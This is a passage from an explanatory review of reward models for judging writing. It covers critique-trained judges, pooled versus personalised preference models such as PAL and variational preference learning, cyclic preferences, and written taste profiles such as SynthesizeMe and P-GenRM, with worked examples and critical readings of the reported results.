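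Wei and colleagues say that the larger generators learned to decide when to plan, which is unsurprising given the size of the penalty. On WritingBench, a set of 1,000 writing tasks, training raised the largest generator's score from 77.1 to 82.4 out of 100. Another language model gave those scores, so they don't show that readers liked the new texts more.

*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses people's written criticisms to teach the judge, because a judge choosing between two texts will often be right by luck. Training that rewards only correct verdicts also rewards any bad reasoning that preceded a lucky guess.

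Their method trains a second model on 12,000 comparisons with human critiques. For any new pair, this model lists the points that a good assessment should cover, then checks which of them the judge got right, left out or got wrong. If m, u and e are the numbers of points in these three groups, the quality of the assessment is

q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

An assessment that gets four points right, omits one and gets one wrong scores 8/11, or 0.73. A mistake lowers the score more than an omission does. The judge receives a reward of 1 plus a multiple of q for a correct verdict, and nothing for a wrong one, however good its assessment. The researchers fear that rewarding good reasons for a wrong verdict would train the judge to write impressive assessments that don't affect its verdict.

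Sometimes every assessment the judge produces for a pair reaches the wrong verdict, so all of them earn the same reward and the judge learns nothing. The judge then revises one of them, given the points it missed or misstated but not which text won. If the revision reaches the right verdict, it replaces the original in training. The second model is needed only during training.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* had already used human critiques in training, but reduced each comparison with a critique to a single number. Li and colleagues report that their method beat that approach and the other training methods they tried on all seven of their tests, with two base models. The tests include LitBench and one from Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu's work on writing quality.

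The training data also included 48,000 pairs without critiques, some of them from LitBench's training set. The LitBench result therefore shows how well the judge learned the taste of Reddit readers, while the writing-quality test is better evidence that its skill carries over to other writing. The critiques came from HelpSteer3, which covers assistants' answers in general, so the judge had little chance to learn how people criticise fiction. Critiques from readers or editors of stories might help more.

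## When raters disagree: from one score to many ideal points

A judge trained on critiques from editors would learn what those editors look for, but other readers may look for something else. Most of the scorers described so far are pooled models, trained on many people's comparisons as if one person had made them all. A pooled model gives a story the same score whoever reads it.

Suppose a generator writes a spare story, an ornate story and one that mixes the two styles. Sixty per cent of readers love spare prose, forty per cent love ornate prose, and everyone quite likes the mixture.

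| Story | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Average value | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 60% |
| Mixed | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 50% |
| Ornate | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 40% |

*An invented example. The win rate is the share of comparisons with the other two stories that a story wins, if readers always pick the one they value more.*

The spare story beats each of the others by 60 to 40, and the mixed story beats the ornate one by the same margin. A Bradley–Terry scorer fitted to these choices gives the spare, mixed and ornate stories scores of about 0.27, 0 and −0.27. Best-of-n therefore picks the spare story, even though the mixed story has the highest average value and the spare one is worth nothing to 40% of readers.

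The scorer correctly predicts 60% of the choices on every pair, and no single ranking could do better. Its accuracy doesn't show that the other 40% of choices reflect a different taste rather than mistakes. A model given each reader's group would predict every choice correctly and could give every reader a story worth 1.

### Why pooled choices reward wins and not value

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove a general version of this result in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They assume unlimited comparisons, with every pair of outputs equally common, and a network that can give each output any score. A Bradley–Terry scorer then ranks the outputs by their Borda count, an output's average chance of beating another output. The name comes from a voting rule that ranks candidates equivalently.

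Training adjusts each output's score until its predicted average win rate matches the actual one. In the example, the formula gives the spare story a 57% chance of beating the mixed one and a 63% chance of beating the ornate one, which average to the 60% in the table. Since a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, the scores rank the outputs in the same order as their actual win rates.

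The Borda count also depends on which other outputs are in the collection. Suppose we add a dull story that everyone values at 0.5. The spare story still wins 60% of its comparisons, but the mixed story beats the dull one every time, which raises its average win rate to 67%. The mixed story now ranks first, although nobody has changed their mind about the original three.

Readers' mistakes can change the order too. People make more mistakes when they value two stories almost equally, so mistakes carry some information about how strong a preference is. Suppose readers always pick a story they like much more, but sometimes fail to pick one they like only slightly more. The mixed story then comes first if they pick their slight favourite less than seven times in eight. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooled comparisons rank outputs by average value if the random differences between judgements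 follow the same well-behaved distribution for every output. The ranking can go wrong when people disagree much more about some outputs than about others.

A better analysis of the same choices can't always fix this. If everyone valued the mixed story at 0.1 instead of 0.8, it would have the lowest average value of the three, but consistent readers would make the same choices as before. An algorithm given only those choices can't distinguish the two cases.

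Raters who understand the system can also gain by lying. Raters who love ornate prose could claim to prefer the mixed story to the ornate one. The mixed story would then win 70% of its comparisons and come first, so these raters would get a story worth 0.8 to them instead of 0.

However, average value may not always be the right aim. The researchers give the example of an assistant for college applicants, where most applicants come from well-off families and would rather not read about grants for poorer students. Including the information still gives a higher average value, because it matters a great deal to the minority. But the researchers also warn that serving whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

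Their own method gives each output a range of possible scores. They tested it on chatbot comparisons in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The model estimated that the answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. This kind of model can show a developer that people disagree about a story, but not which readers will like it.

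### Better raters or a shared core of quality

Gwern argues that hiring better raters, such as professional editors, or a more representative group of them only changes whose tastes go into the average. In the example, a panel with 60% lovers of ornate prose would put the ornate story first and fail the other readers. Gwern compares a single standard of taste to a suit cut to fit everybody, which may fit nobody, and argues that the only panel that could fix this is one person, the current user.

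Gwern is most concerned about heavy selection, where one wants a sample good enough to be one in 10,000 or rarer. Suppose half of the variation in each reader's taste is common to everyone and half is personal. A perfect pooled scorer then has a correlation of 0.71 with any one reader's taste. As in the earlier table, its pick of the best of 100 stories gains that reader 1.78 standard deviations instead of 2.51. The loss is larger with 10,000 stories, where the gain is 2.72 instead of 3.85.

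The same numbers show why a shared core of quality would still be valuable. The pooled scorer achieves 71% of the possible gain without any information about the reader, and its pick from 10,000 stories is better than a perfect personal pick from 100. Nearly everyone dislikes a garbled plot or a burst of noise in a song, and comparisons from strangers can train a scorer to penalize them. Gwern's objection is therefore much stronger for outputs without such faults.

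Finding out how much each kind of taste matters requires studying people, and developers may not have done so. Gwern once asked the developer of a major new image generator how much of the variation in its ratings came from differences between individuals, and reports that the developer had no idea. Many comparison datasets don't record who made each choice.

### PAL: a user as a mixture of prototypes

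Even when a developer knows who made each choice, few users would make enough comparisons for the developer to train a separate scorer for each one. *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead shares most of the model among all users and learns only a few numbers for each.

Their method builds on the ideal point model, which the psychologist Coombs proposed in 1950. It represents each output as a point in a space and each user as another point, which stands for what that user likes best. The nearer an output is to the user's ideal point, the higher its score:

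score of x for user i = −‖f(x) − f(aᵢ)‖²

Here x is the list of numbers that an existing network produces for an output and its prompt, aᵢ is the user's ideal point, and ‖ ‖² is the squared distance. The function f is a learned network, shared by all users, that maps outputs into a space where outputs that people regard as similar are close together. The difference between two outputs' scores determines the chance that the user prefers one to the other, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

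PAL doesn't let the ideal point be just anywhere. It learns K typical ideal points, called prototypes, and makes each user a weighted average of them:

aᵢ = wᵢ₁p₁ + wᵢ₂p₂ + … + wᵢₖpₖ

The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. Training fits f and the prototypes to everyone's comparisons, and each user's weights to that user's comparisons alone.

In the simplest case, the stories lie on a line, with the spare one at 0, the mixed one at 0.5 and the ornate one at 1, and the prototypes are at the two ends. A reader with a weight of 0.3 on the ornate prototype has an ideal point at 0.3. The spare story scores −0.09, the mixed one −0.04 and the ornate one −0.49, so this reader likes a little ornament but not a lot. A score that only rose or only fell with the amount of ornament couldn't represent this taste.

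Placing a new reader on the line takes very few questions. A reader who prefers the mixed story to the spare one must have an ideal point above 0.25, halfway between the two. If they also prefer it to the ornate story, their ideal point must be below 0.75. A choice between stories at 0.4 and 0.6 then shows which side of 0.5 the point is on. Real choices include mistakes, so PAL looks for the weights that best fit all of the new user's comparisons, keeping f and the prototypes fixed. Before the user has made any comparisons, it can start from the average of existing users.

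Expanding the square shows why so few comparisons can be enough. If w is the reader's ideal point on the line, then

−(x − w)² = −x² + 2wx − w²

The term −x² is the same for every reader, so everyone's comparisons help to estimate it. The term −w² doesn't depend on the story, so it cancels when a reader compares two stories, leaving 2wx as the only term that differs between readers. Chen and colleagues prove for a simplified version of PAL that the number of comparisons needed per user grows with the number of prototypes, not with the length of the list of numbers describing each output. But the proof requires the number of users to be on the order of that length squared, or about a million people for a list of 1,000 numbers.

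Most of the experiments use a second version, PAL-B, in which the user's point also depends on the prompt. For example, someone may want spare prose in a thriller and ornate prose in a fairy tale.

The text experiment used pairs of summaries of Reddit posts and two groups of users who differed only in whether they preferred long or short summaries. PAL was 92.8% accurate for users in its training data. For new users it reached 91.6% after ten comparisons each, while an earlier personalised method reached 55.3% at best. This gap exaggerates PAL's advantage, because the earlier method treated all new users alike. The task is also very easy, since one choice between a long summary and a short one is almost enough to identify a user's group. Taste in stories is unlikely to be so simple.

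For images, PAL was trained and tested on Pick-a-Pic, a public collection of people's choices between generated pictures. On test pairs that neither model had seen, PAL was 70.0% accurate and PickScore, a pooled scorer trained on the same data, was 68.0% accurate. Training PAL meant fitting about 6 million parameters, compared with nearly a billion for PickScore. But PAL could beat existing scorers with a single prototype, which gives every user the same taste, so the improvement is not evidence for personalisation.

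This may mean that people largely agree about pictures. Chen and colleagues instead blame the way such collections are made, since strict instructions push raters towards the same criteria and a few users make a disproportionate share of the choices. To test PAL on users who clearly disagreed, they tinted some of the pictures and invented one group of users who liked red and another who liked blue. On this data, PAL was 95.2% accurate and the pooled model 75.4%.

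PAL still has trouble with users whose taste lies outside the range of the prototypes. If a reader's ideal point on the line were 1.4, PAL would place it at 1 and wrongly predict that the reader prefers a story at 1 to one at 1.5. The researchers suggest adding prototypes as new kinds of user appear.

### Hidden vectors and shared reward functions

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) replaces PAL's fitting step with a second network, the encoder. The encoder takes a few of a user's choices and estimates a hidden vector, a list of numbers that represents the user's taste. The scorer takes both this vector and the output, so the same story can get different scores for different users.

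The encoder returns a bell curve for each number in the vector, wide if the choices leave the user's taste unclear. Training draws a vector from these curves, checks how well the scorer then predicts the user's choices, and adjusts both networks. The loss is

−log P(choices given z) + KL(q(z), p(z))

where z is the hidden vector, q is the encoder's estimate and p is a standard distribution chosen in advance. The KL term charges the encoder for straying from p, so it has to earn any precise claim about a user by predicting that user's choices better.

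The model needs no further training for a new user, because the encoder can turn their choices into a vector at once. The width of the curves also shows which questions would be most informative. In simulated robot tasks, choosing questions this way halved the number needed for the same performance.

Comparisons don't fix the scale of a score, so a scorer that uses a vector for each user may give one user scores between 0 and 1 and another scores between 0 and 50. A generator trained for both would then be optimized mostly for the second user. Poddar and colleagues address this by replacing each score with the average probability that the user would prefer that output to others, which always lies between 0 and 1.

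| Data | What the users disagree about | Pooled | Personal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, new users (Chen and colleagues) | Long or short | 55.4% | 91.6% |
| Tinted pictures (Chen and colleagues) | Red or blue | 75.4% | 95.2% |
| Pets, disputed pairs (Poddar and colleagues) | The order of two animals | 63.3% | 100% |
| Pets, all pairs (Poddar and colleagues) | The order of two animals | 94.9% | 100% |
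| Assistant answers, two users (Poddar and colleagues) | Helpfulness or honesty | 49.8% | 74.8% |
| Assistant answers, four users (Poddar and colleagues) | Which of four qualities matters | 53.5% | 61.5% |

*Accuracy of pooled and personal models. The researchers invented the disagreement in every row. The figures from Poddar and colleagues are for models built on GPT-2.*

The two rows for pets show that high overall accuracy can hide a failure. Both simulated users agreed about the best and worst animal, so the pooled model was right about nearly all pairs, but it did little better than chance where the users disagreed. With assistant answers, the researchers removed the pairs on which all users agreed, which forces a pooled model's accuracy close to 50%. These results show that personal models can find large, simple differences in taste, but not how much they would help with real readers.

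Several other projects describe a user by weights on a small set of scorers. *LoRe* (2025) learns a handful of basic reward functions from everyone's comparisons. A user's score for an output is a weighted sum of them:

r(x) = w₁R₁(x) + w₂R₂(x) + … + wₖRₖ(x)

This is called a low-rank model because it assumes that a few numbers per user and per story are enough to reconstruct a large table of scores. For 1,000 users and 10,000 stories, the table has ten million entries. With five reward functions, the model needs five numbers per user and five per story, or 55,000 in all. For a new user, the reward functions stay fixed and the model learns only the five weights, much as in PAL.

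LoRe's weights must be non-negative and add up to 1, so it can't represent a reader who dislikes something that all its reward functions favour. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) allows negative weights and tries to separate the preferences users share from those on which they differ. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) instead gives each user a small adjustment to the network's own weights, built from components that all users share.

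*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) tested a low-rank model with human participants. The system chose questions to reduce its uncertainty about each participant's weights, then had a language model rewrite a standard answer to suit that participant. Some participants preferred the personalised answer nearly every time, while others were close to indifferent. This would be expected if much of taste is shared, since people near the average have little to gain from personalisation. Alternatively, the model may have failed to learn the indifferent participants' tastes.

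### Preferences that go in a circle

All of these personal models assume that each user can rank outputs from best to worst, but one person's choices may not allow that. Suppose a reader picks the story with the better plot, but goes by style when the plots are close. Story A scores 1 for plot and 3 for style, B scores 2 for both, and C scores 3 for plot and 1 for style. If a difference of 1 in plot counts as close, the reader picks A over B and B over C for their style, but C over A for its plot.

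No set of single scores can fit a circle like this, as *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) points out. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, get round this by giving each output a pair of numbers, or several pairs. With one pair each, the preference for a over b is

s(a over b) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

and the usual curve converts s into the chance that a wins. Swapping a and b reverses the sign of s, so the two chances always add up to 1. If the second number is 1 for every output, the formula reduces to a₁ − b₁, which is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. The researchers call theirs the General Preference Model.

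To represent the cycle, place the three stories evenly around a circle: A at (1, 0), B at (−0.5, 0.866) and C at (−0.5, −0.866). Then

s(A over B) = 1 × 0.866 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.866

s(B over C) = (−0.5) × (−0.866) − 0.866 × (−0.5) = 0.866

s(C over A) = (−0.5) × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866

Each story therefore has a 70% chance of beating the next one in the cycle. The full model also multiplies s by a number that depends on the prompt. If that number is 5, the chance rises to 99%.

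Zhang and colleagues deliberately built four sets of cyclic comparisons from rated assistant answers. Their model got 100% on each, and a Bradley–Terry scorer got between 50% and 63%. The Bradley–Terry scorer could get at most 67%, because any strict order of three items gets at least one pair in the cycle wrong. Since the cycles were constructed, the result doesn't show how often people's preferences form them.

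On RewardBench, an ordinary public test, the General Preference Model raised average accuracy from 74.9% to 82.3% with a 2-billion-parameter network, but only from 90.6% to 91.9% with an 8-billion-parameter one. The researchers then used the model to train a generator and had GPT-4-turbo compare the generator's answers with its own. The generator had a higher win rate than one trained with a Bradley–Terry scorer in all 12 comparisons. After a correction for length, its win rate was lower in 10 of the 12, so longer answers accounted for much of the apparent improvement.

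The General Preference Model doesn't take the reader's identity as an input, so it is still a pooled model. Pooled data can contain cycles even if every reader is perfectly consistent. If a third of readers rank three stories A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The General Preference Model can represent these majorities exactly and still predict only 67% of individual choices correctly. A personal model that took each reader's group as an input could predict all of them.

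A cycle also leaves a developer with no best story to pick. Zhang and colleagues train their generator on how strongly each output is preferred, on average, to a sample of other outputs. In the three-story cycle, all three averages are equal. The training signal is again one number per output, and like the Borda count, it depends on which other outputs are in the comparison.

In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) treat each pair of numbers as a separate dimension of quality. For every prompt, the generator writes eight answers. The method scores each answer against the others on each dimension, then rescales the scores so that all dimensions vary equally before adding them up.

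Rescaling makes it harder for the generator to exploit one dimension. An answer might score 2 standard deviations better than the others on a dimension that mostly tracks length, and 1.5 worse on each of two other dimensions. With equal weights, its total is −1, so training discourages it. Without rescaling, if the length dimension varied ten times as widely as the others, the total would be +17. A monitor also checks whether the differences between answers are becoming concentrated on one dimension. If so, it reduces that dimension's weight and strengthens the KL penalty.

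The trained generator had a length-corrected win rate of 56.5%, compared with 41.9% for one trained with a Bradley–Terry scorer and the same form of reinforcement learning. Its answers were also shorter. GPT-4-turbo was again the judge, so the result doesn't show that people would prefer the answers. The ability to represent cyclic preferences probably contributed little to the gain. One pair of numbers is enough to represent a three-item cycle, but the win rate with one pair was only 44.2%, and most of the gain came from increasing to three pairs. The method seems useful mainly as a defence against over-optimisation, which is a problem for personal scorers too.

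### How much disagreement is taste and how much is noise

A personal model can help only if people's choices differ for lasting reasons. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some answers in preference data reflect no underlying preference, because people will pick an option when asked even if they have no opinion. A personal model trained on such answers would be fitting noise.

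The most direct way to check whether raters are consistent is to ask the same person twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of assistant answers again after three days. They preferred the same answer again 73.9% of the time (34 of 46) if they had first called it much better, and 58.6% of the time if they had called it slightly better. The sample is tiny and the task wasn't creative, but the results suggest that much of the apparent disagreement between people could be inconsistency within them.

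Comparing such a figure with how often different people agree roughly separates taste from noise. Suppose two readers agree on 67% of pairs, and a reader who judges a pair twice makes the same choice 75% of the time. Under the bell-curve assumptions used for best-of-n, about 50% of the variation in their judgements is shared taste, 21% is personal taste and 29% is noise. A perfect pooled model would predict 75% of choices correctly, and a perfect personal model 82%. With the same agreement between readers, personal taste would account for none of the variation if readers repeated their own choices only 67% of the time, and half of it if they always repeated them.

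*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to record who prefers what. The researchers recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and asked about their backgrounds, their values and what they wanted from a language model. Of these, 1,396 then talked with 21 models on topics they chose. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a number from 1 to 100, which participants couldn't see. Participants then continued with the model they had rated highest and rated two answers at each turn.

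PRISM contains 68,371 rated answers, about 49 per person, and links each rating to the person's anonymous identifier and profile. A developer can therefore train a model on some of one person's ratings and test it on the rest.

In the survey, people largely agreed that answers should be factual, fluent and helpful. On average, they rated the importance of these qualities at 86 to 89 out of 100, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. They agreed much less about creativity and values. The importance of a model sharing the user's values averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26. This fits the idea that people share some basic standards and otherwise differ by personal taste, with creative work largely a matter of taste. But these ratings were about what matters in general, and they were only weakly related to the reasons people later gave for choosing particular answers.

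PRISM's data can't directly show how much of the disagreement is taste and how much is noise. Participants wrote their own messages, so two people rarely judged the same answer, and no one was asked to rate an answer again later. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the slider adds some noise to each person's ratings.

Researchers can still test for personal taste indirectly, by checking whether a personal model predicts held-out choices better than an equally capable pooled model does. If it does, the improvement must come from something stable about the person, because a momentary slip doesn't help predict that person's other choices. The size of the improvement is a minimum for the effect of personal taste, since a better model, or more choices from each person, might improve the predictions further.

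## A user's taste written out in words

PAL and the hidden-vector models represent each user by a few numbers that nobody can read and only one scorer can use. A taste profile describes the user in ordinary language, such as "likes dry humour, dislikes tidy endings". A judging model can use the profile, the request and the two outputs to predict which output this person would pick. One general model serves everybody, so a new user needs only a new profile. The profile could also describe someone's taste in pictures, as in a system called PIGReward, or their opinions. Most experiments so far have used answers from chat assistants, and few have used stories.

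### From four choices to a profile

Suppose a reader has compared four pairs of short stories.

| Pair | Picked | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two sisters argue about selling a house, and the story stops before they agree | The sisters make up, and the narrator explains what home means |
| 2 | A funeral, told mostly in dialogue | A funeral, told mostly through the weather |
| 3 | A widower makes dry jokes about his cooking | A widower weeps over a photograph |
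| 4 | A letter arrives and nobody opens it | A letter arrives and reveals the family secret |

*An invented example.*

A language model might turn these choices into a profile of three lines:

- Likes endings that leave the main question open.
- Prefers dialogue to description.
- Enjoys dry humour about sad subjects and dislikes open sentiment.

The fifth pair is about two brothers clearing out their late father's workshop. In story A, they bicker and joke over the tools, and nobody has claimed the lathe by the end. In story B, one brother remembers his father's hands at length and forgives him in the last line. Story A fits the profile better on all three counts. A pooled model might well score B higher if most readers like a moving ending.

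It is hard to tell whether the profile is right. Suppose the reader also picked the shorter story every time. "Likes short stories" then explains the four choices just as well, and if A is longer than B, it predicts the opposite choice. A feature unrelated to the reader's taste has a 1 in 8 chance of pointing the same way in all four pairs. If a language model checks 40 such features, about five will seem to explain all four choices. Testing those five on four more choices would probably eliminate them all.

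### Profiles learned from a person's own writing

Many people have never compared two stories for a researcher, but they have written thousands of emails that a model can learn from. *Unsupervised Human Preference Learning* (Shashidhar, Chinta et al., 2024) uses people's own texts to train small models called preference agents. A large language model first reduces an email to bullet points and writes a new email from them. It then compares the new email with the real one and writes rules for making the new one more like it, such as leaving out the greeting. The preference agent learns to predict these rules from the bullet points. When the user wants a new email, the agent writes the rules and the large model follows them.

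The researchers tried this on emails, Amazon reviews and articles from *The New Yorker*. Human judges found the result closer to the author's real text than the large model's unaided attempt 84.5% of the time. It also won 73.4% of comparisons with a large model that had seen a few examples of the author's writing. With GPT-4o as the judge, the figures were lower, at 74.1% and 62.0%. Human judges preferred the full method only 52.0% of the time over a variant that drew its rules from the real text alone, so comparing that text with a plain version may not have been necessary.

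Preference agents guide a generator and don't score anything. *PersRM-R1* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a judge that reads a sample of someone's writing and scores two new texts by how well each matches the sample. In most training pairs, the better text was either another piece by the same author or the sample with up to six words replaced by synonyms. The worse text came from another author or from a language model, which sometimes imitated the author's style. Training began with a larger model's written comparisons and continued with reinforcement learning, where the reward was 1 for a correct verdict, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for an answer in the wrong format.

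With a single writing sample, the 7-billion-parameter version of PersRM-R1 was 93.8% accurate on news articles, 94.6% on a collection of emails and essays, and 92.3% on kinds of writing it hadn't trained on, such as blogs and chat logs. Three samples raised each figure by half a point or less. Standard scorers got between 63% and 69%. An ordinary 70-billion-parameter Llama model with no special training did about as well as PersRM-R1, so PersRM-R1's main achievement is reaching similar accuracy at a tenth of the size. The tests cover very few people, with only five authors in the first two and three in the last.

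Reinforcement learning also led the judge to use criteria that weren't in its examples. One author answered a question about sex discrimination with an essay built entirely around his time as a male secretary. The judge listed "Argumentation Grounded in Personal Narrative" as a criterion and favoured the text that used the same kind of argument.

All this measures whether a text resembles what a person writes, which may differ from what they like to read. Someone who writes terse emails may love long Victorian novels. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) has the same limitation. Its ranker needs only a user's past texts, not their choices, but its test gives higher scores to candidates that share wording with what the user wrote.

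### SynthesizeMe: explanations that must predict other choices

Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, start from a user's choices and try to screen out misleading explanations. They show a language model some of the user's past pairs, have it guess, with reasons, which answer the user picked, and discard the reasoning behind wrong guesses. They repeat this ten times with different random pairs and keep the set of explanations that best helps the model predict the user's other choices. The language model then writes a persona from those explanations. Finally, the researchers search for the past choices that are most useful as examples and give the judge both the persona and the examples.

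Ryan and colleagues built a test set, PersonalRewardBench, from PRISM and Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two chat models. They kept only users with at least five comparisons and requests on which tastes might plausibly differ. They also removed easy pairs by keeping only those on which five judging models disagreed.

A Llama judge with 70 billion parameters scored 56.7% on the Chatbot Arena pairs with no information about the user, and 62.0% with the persona and examples. On PRISM, the figures were 54.4% and 57.0%. The gain came entirely from the examples. Alone, they gave 62.0% on Chatbot Arena and 57.8% on PRISM, while the persona alone gave 53.7% and 53.8%, slightly lower than with no user information. A persona did help an 8-billion-parameter judge when the instructions for writing it had come from the larger model, raising accuracy on Chatbot Arena from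 53.7% to 59.2%. The margin of error on Chatbot Arena is about four points, so the value of the persona remains unclear.

A pooled scorer trained on other comparisons from the same two sources beat all of these, reaching 71.5% and 63.5%. Adding personas to its input changed the results by less than the margin of error. A developer with thousands of relevant comparisons should therefore probably train a pooled scorer first.

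### P-GenRM: a new profile for every request

SynthesizeMe writes one persona for each user, but people want different things on different occasions. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, February 2026) gives the example of someone who likes brief answers while driving and expressive ones in casual settings. For each request, its model reads three of the user's past choices and any stated preferences, then writes a new profile of what the user probably wants this time. It also lists weighted criteria and scores each answer against them.

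The paper prints two of these profiles for the same user. When the user wanted music recommendations, helpfulness got 30 points out of 100, factual accuracy 20, clarity 15 and creativity 10. When the user asked about moral responsibility, accuracy, now combined with nuance, rose to 25 and clarity to 20, while philosophical engagement, at 15 points, replaced creativity. The profiles adapt to the request, but 65 points in the first and 75 in the second go to helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, which nearly everyone wants.

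Training has three stages. First, OpenAI's o3 model writes example profiles and evaluations from users' choices and stated preferences, and a Llama model learns to imitate a filtered set of them. Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model no longer sees the stated preferences and must infer them from past choices. The reward is

R = 0.5 × coverage + 1 × verdict

Here coverage is another language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how well the evaluation reflects what the user had said they wanted. The verdict counts as 1 if the model scores the user's choice higher and 0 otherwise. A correct verdict with a coverage of 0.6 gets a reward of 1.3. A wrong verdict with perfect coverage still gets 0.5, whereas *EnGRICH* would give it 0. In the third stage, the share of difficult pairs gradually rises and the reward depends only on the verdict.

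On the Chatbot Arena pairs, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 56.4% before training, then 66.8%, 71.1% and 72.7% after each of the three stages. The table compares it with other methods the researchers ran on models of the same size.

| Method | What it has on the user | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained judge | Nothing | 56.4% | 52.0% |
| Untrained judge with SynthesizeMe | Persona and examples | 61.1% | 54.7% |
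| PAL | Weights on prototypes | 57.3% | 56.7% |
| Variational preference learning | Hidden vector | 58.1% | 58.3% |
| Pooled scorer | Nothing | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| Pooled scorer with SynthesizeMe | Persona and examples | 69.8% | 62.8% |
| P-GenRM | Three choices and a new profile | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM, 24 evaluations per pair | The same, plus similar users | 75.9% | 68.1% |

*Accuracy on PersonalRewardBench, from Zhang and colleagues.*

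P-GenRM beats the pooled scorer with SynthesizeMe by an average of 2.31 percentage points across both datasets and two model sizes, and the paper reports this as its headline gain. P-GenRM beats the plain pooled scorer by an average of 3.1 points.

### What similar users add

The last row of the table depends on what Zhang and colleagues call user prototypes. They convert each written profile into a list of numbers, sort the profiles into 50 clusters, and take the centre of each cluster as a prototype. P-GenRM uses these prototypes mainly to find people with similar tastes, whereas PAL represents each user as a mixture of prototypes.

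Profiles that use similar words don't always come from people who make similar choices, so the researchers adjust the prototypes. They add together a prototype, the current request and a weighted average of the user's past choices, which gives more weight to those that bear on the request. The result is a vector z. If y₊ is the list of numbers for the answer the user picked and y₋ the list for the other, the loss is

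−log σ(z·y₊ − z·y₋)

where z·y multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. This is the Bradley–Terry loss with z·y as the score. Two penalties keep each prototype close to the centre of its cluster and stop it from moving too far in one step. Afterwards, each profile joins the nearest prototype.

P-GenRM scores a new pair of answers several times from the user's own history, writing a different profile each time. It also scores the pair using the histories of the most similar users. An answer's final score is its average score from the user's history plus its average score from the similar users' histories.

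The best combination was 16 evaluations from the user's history and 8 from similar users, which raised accuracy by 3.2 points on Chatbot Arena and 2.7 on PRISM, the further gain of about 3% that the paper reports. Most of this gain seems to come from averaging out the model's inconsistency, because 32 evaluations from the user's history alone came within half a point of the same result. Including similar users mainly reduces the computation needed. Using 16 similar users instead of 8 eliminated the gain, perhaps because the extra eight weren't similar enough.

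Three past choices seem to be enough. Accuracy on Chatbot Arena was 59.8% with one choice, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. The experiment is worth repeating, because it is odd for accuracy to rise eight points with the third choice and not at all with the fourth.

Zhang and colleagues also used P-GenRM to train a generator. Three language models, not people, rated how well the generator's answers suited each user, and its average rating rose from 2.95 to 3.35 out of 5 after training. A generator with 70 billion parameters that didn't have this training averaged 3.16.

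### Whether the gains come from personal taste

P-GenRM's lead over the pooled scorer can't be credited to personal taste alone, because P-GenRM also reasons before it scores and was trained on o3's examples. A better test keeps the model the same and changes only the history. With eight similar users' histories in place of the user's own, accuracy was 66.9% on Chatbot Arena and 57.7% on PRISM, six to eight points below a single evaluation with the right history. The user's own choices therefore matter, but the drop probably exaggerates how much the right history adds, since a wrong history can make predictions worse than no history would.

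Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, found much smaller gains from personal information. Using 29,347 rated answers from PRISM, they compared several ways to predict held-out choices. The best use of personal information improved accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, while switching to a stronger pooled model improved it by 1.11. They also cite PRISM-X, a follow-up with 530 PRISM participants two years later, in which training on a person's own data gave only marginal gains over pooled data.

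Part of the difference comes from the choice of pairs. PersonalRewardBench keeps only disputed pairs, while Chen and colleagues used nearly all of PRISM's answers to opening messages, without filtering for disagreement. They found stable differences between people, especially in how much each person cared about length, but with a median of six conversations per person, they couldn't estimate these differences well enough to make much use of them. A model that has learned from many other users which tastes tend to occur together may learn more from the same six conversations, which could be another reason for P-GenRM's better results.

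### When only the user's criteria should matter

A benchmark made from real choices mixes personal taste with general quality and slips of attention. Ma, Gao and colleagues tried to isolate the personal part in *Personalized RewardBench* (April 2026), which is separate from the similarly named PersonalRewardBench. They started from 2,830 questions posted on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, each with the poster's own account of what they needed. An earlier project had turned these accounts into about five criteria per question. Gemini 3 Flash then wrote two answers to each question, one that met the criteria and one meant to avoid them. The first counts as the user's preferred answer.

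Five annotators rated all the answers from 1 to 5, and the researchers rewrote those the annotators found unsatisfactory. On the user's criteria, the preferred answers averaged between 4.8 and 4.9 and the others about 1.5. Both kinds were good in general, but the preferred answers averaged at least 4.9 for helpfulness and the others between 4.3 and 4.6. The gaps in accuracy and relevance were smaller.

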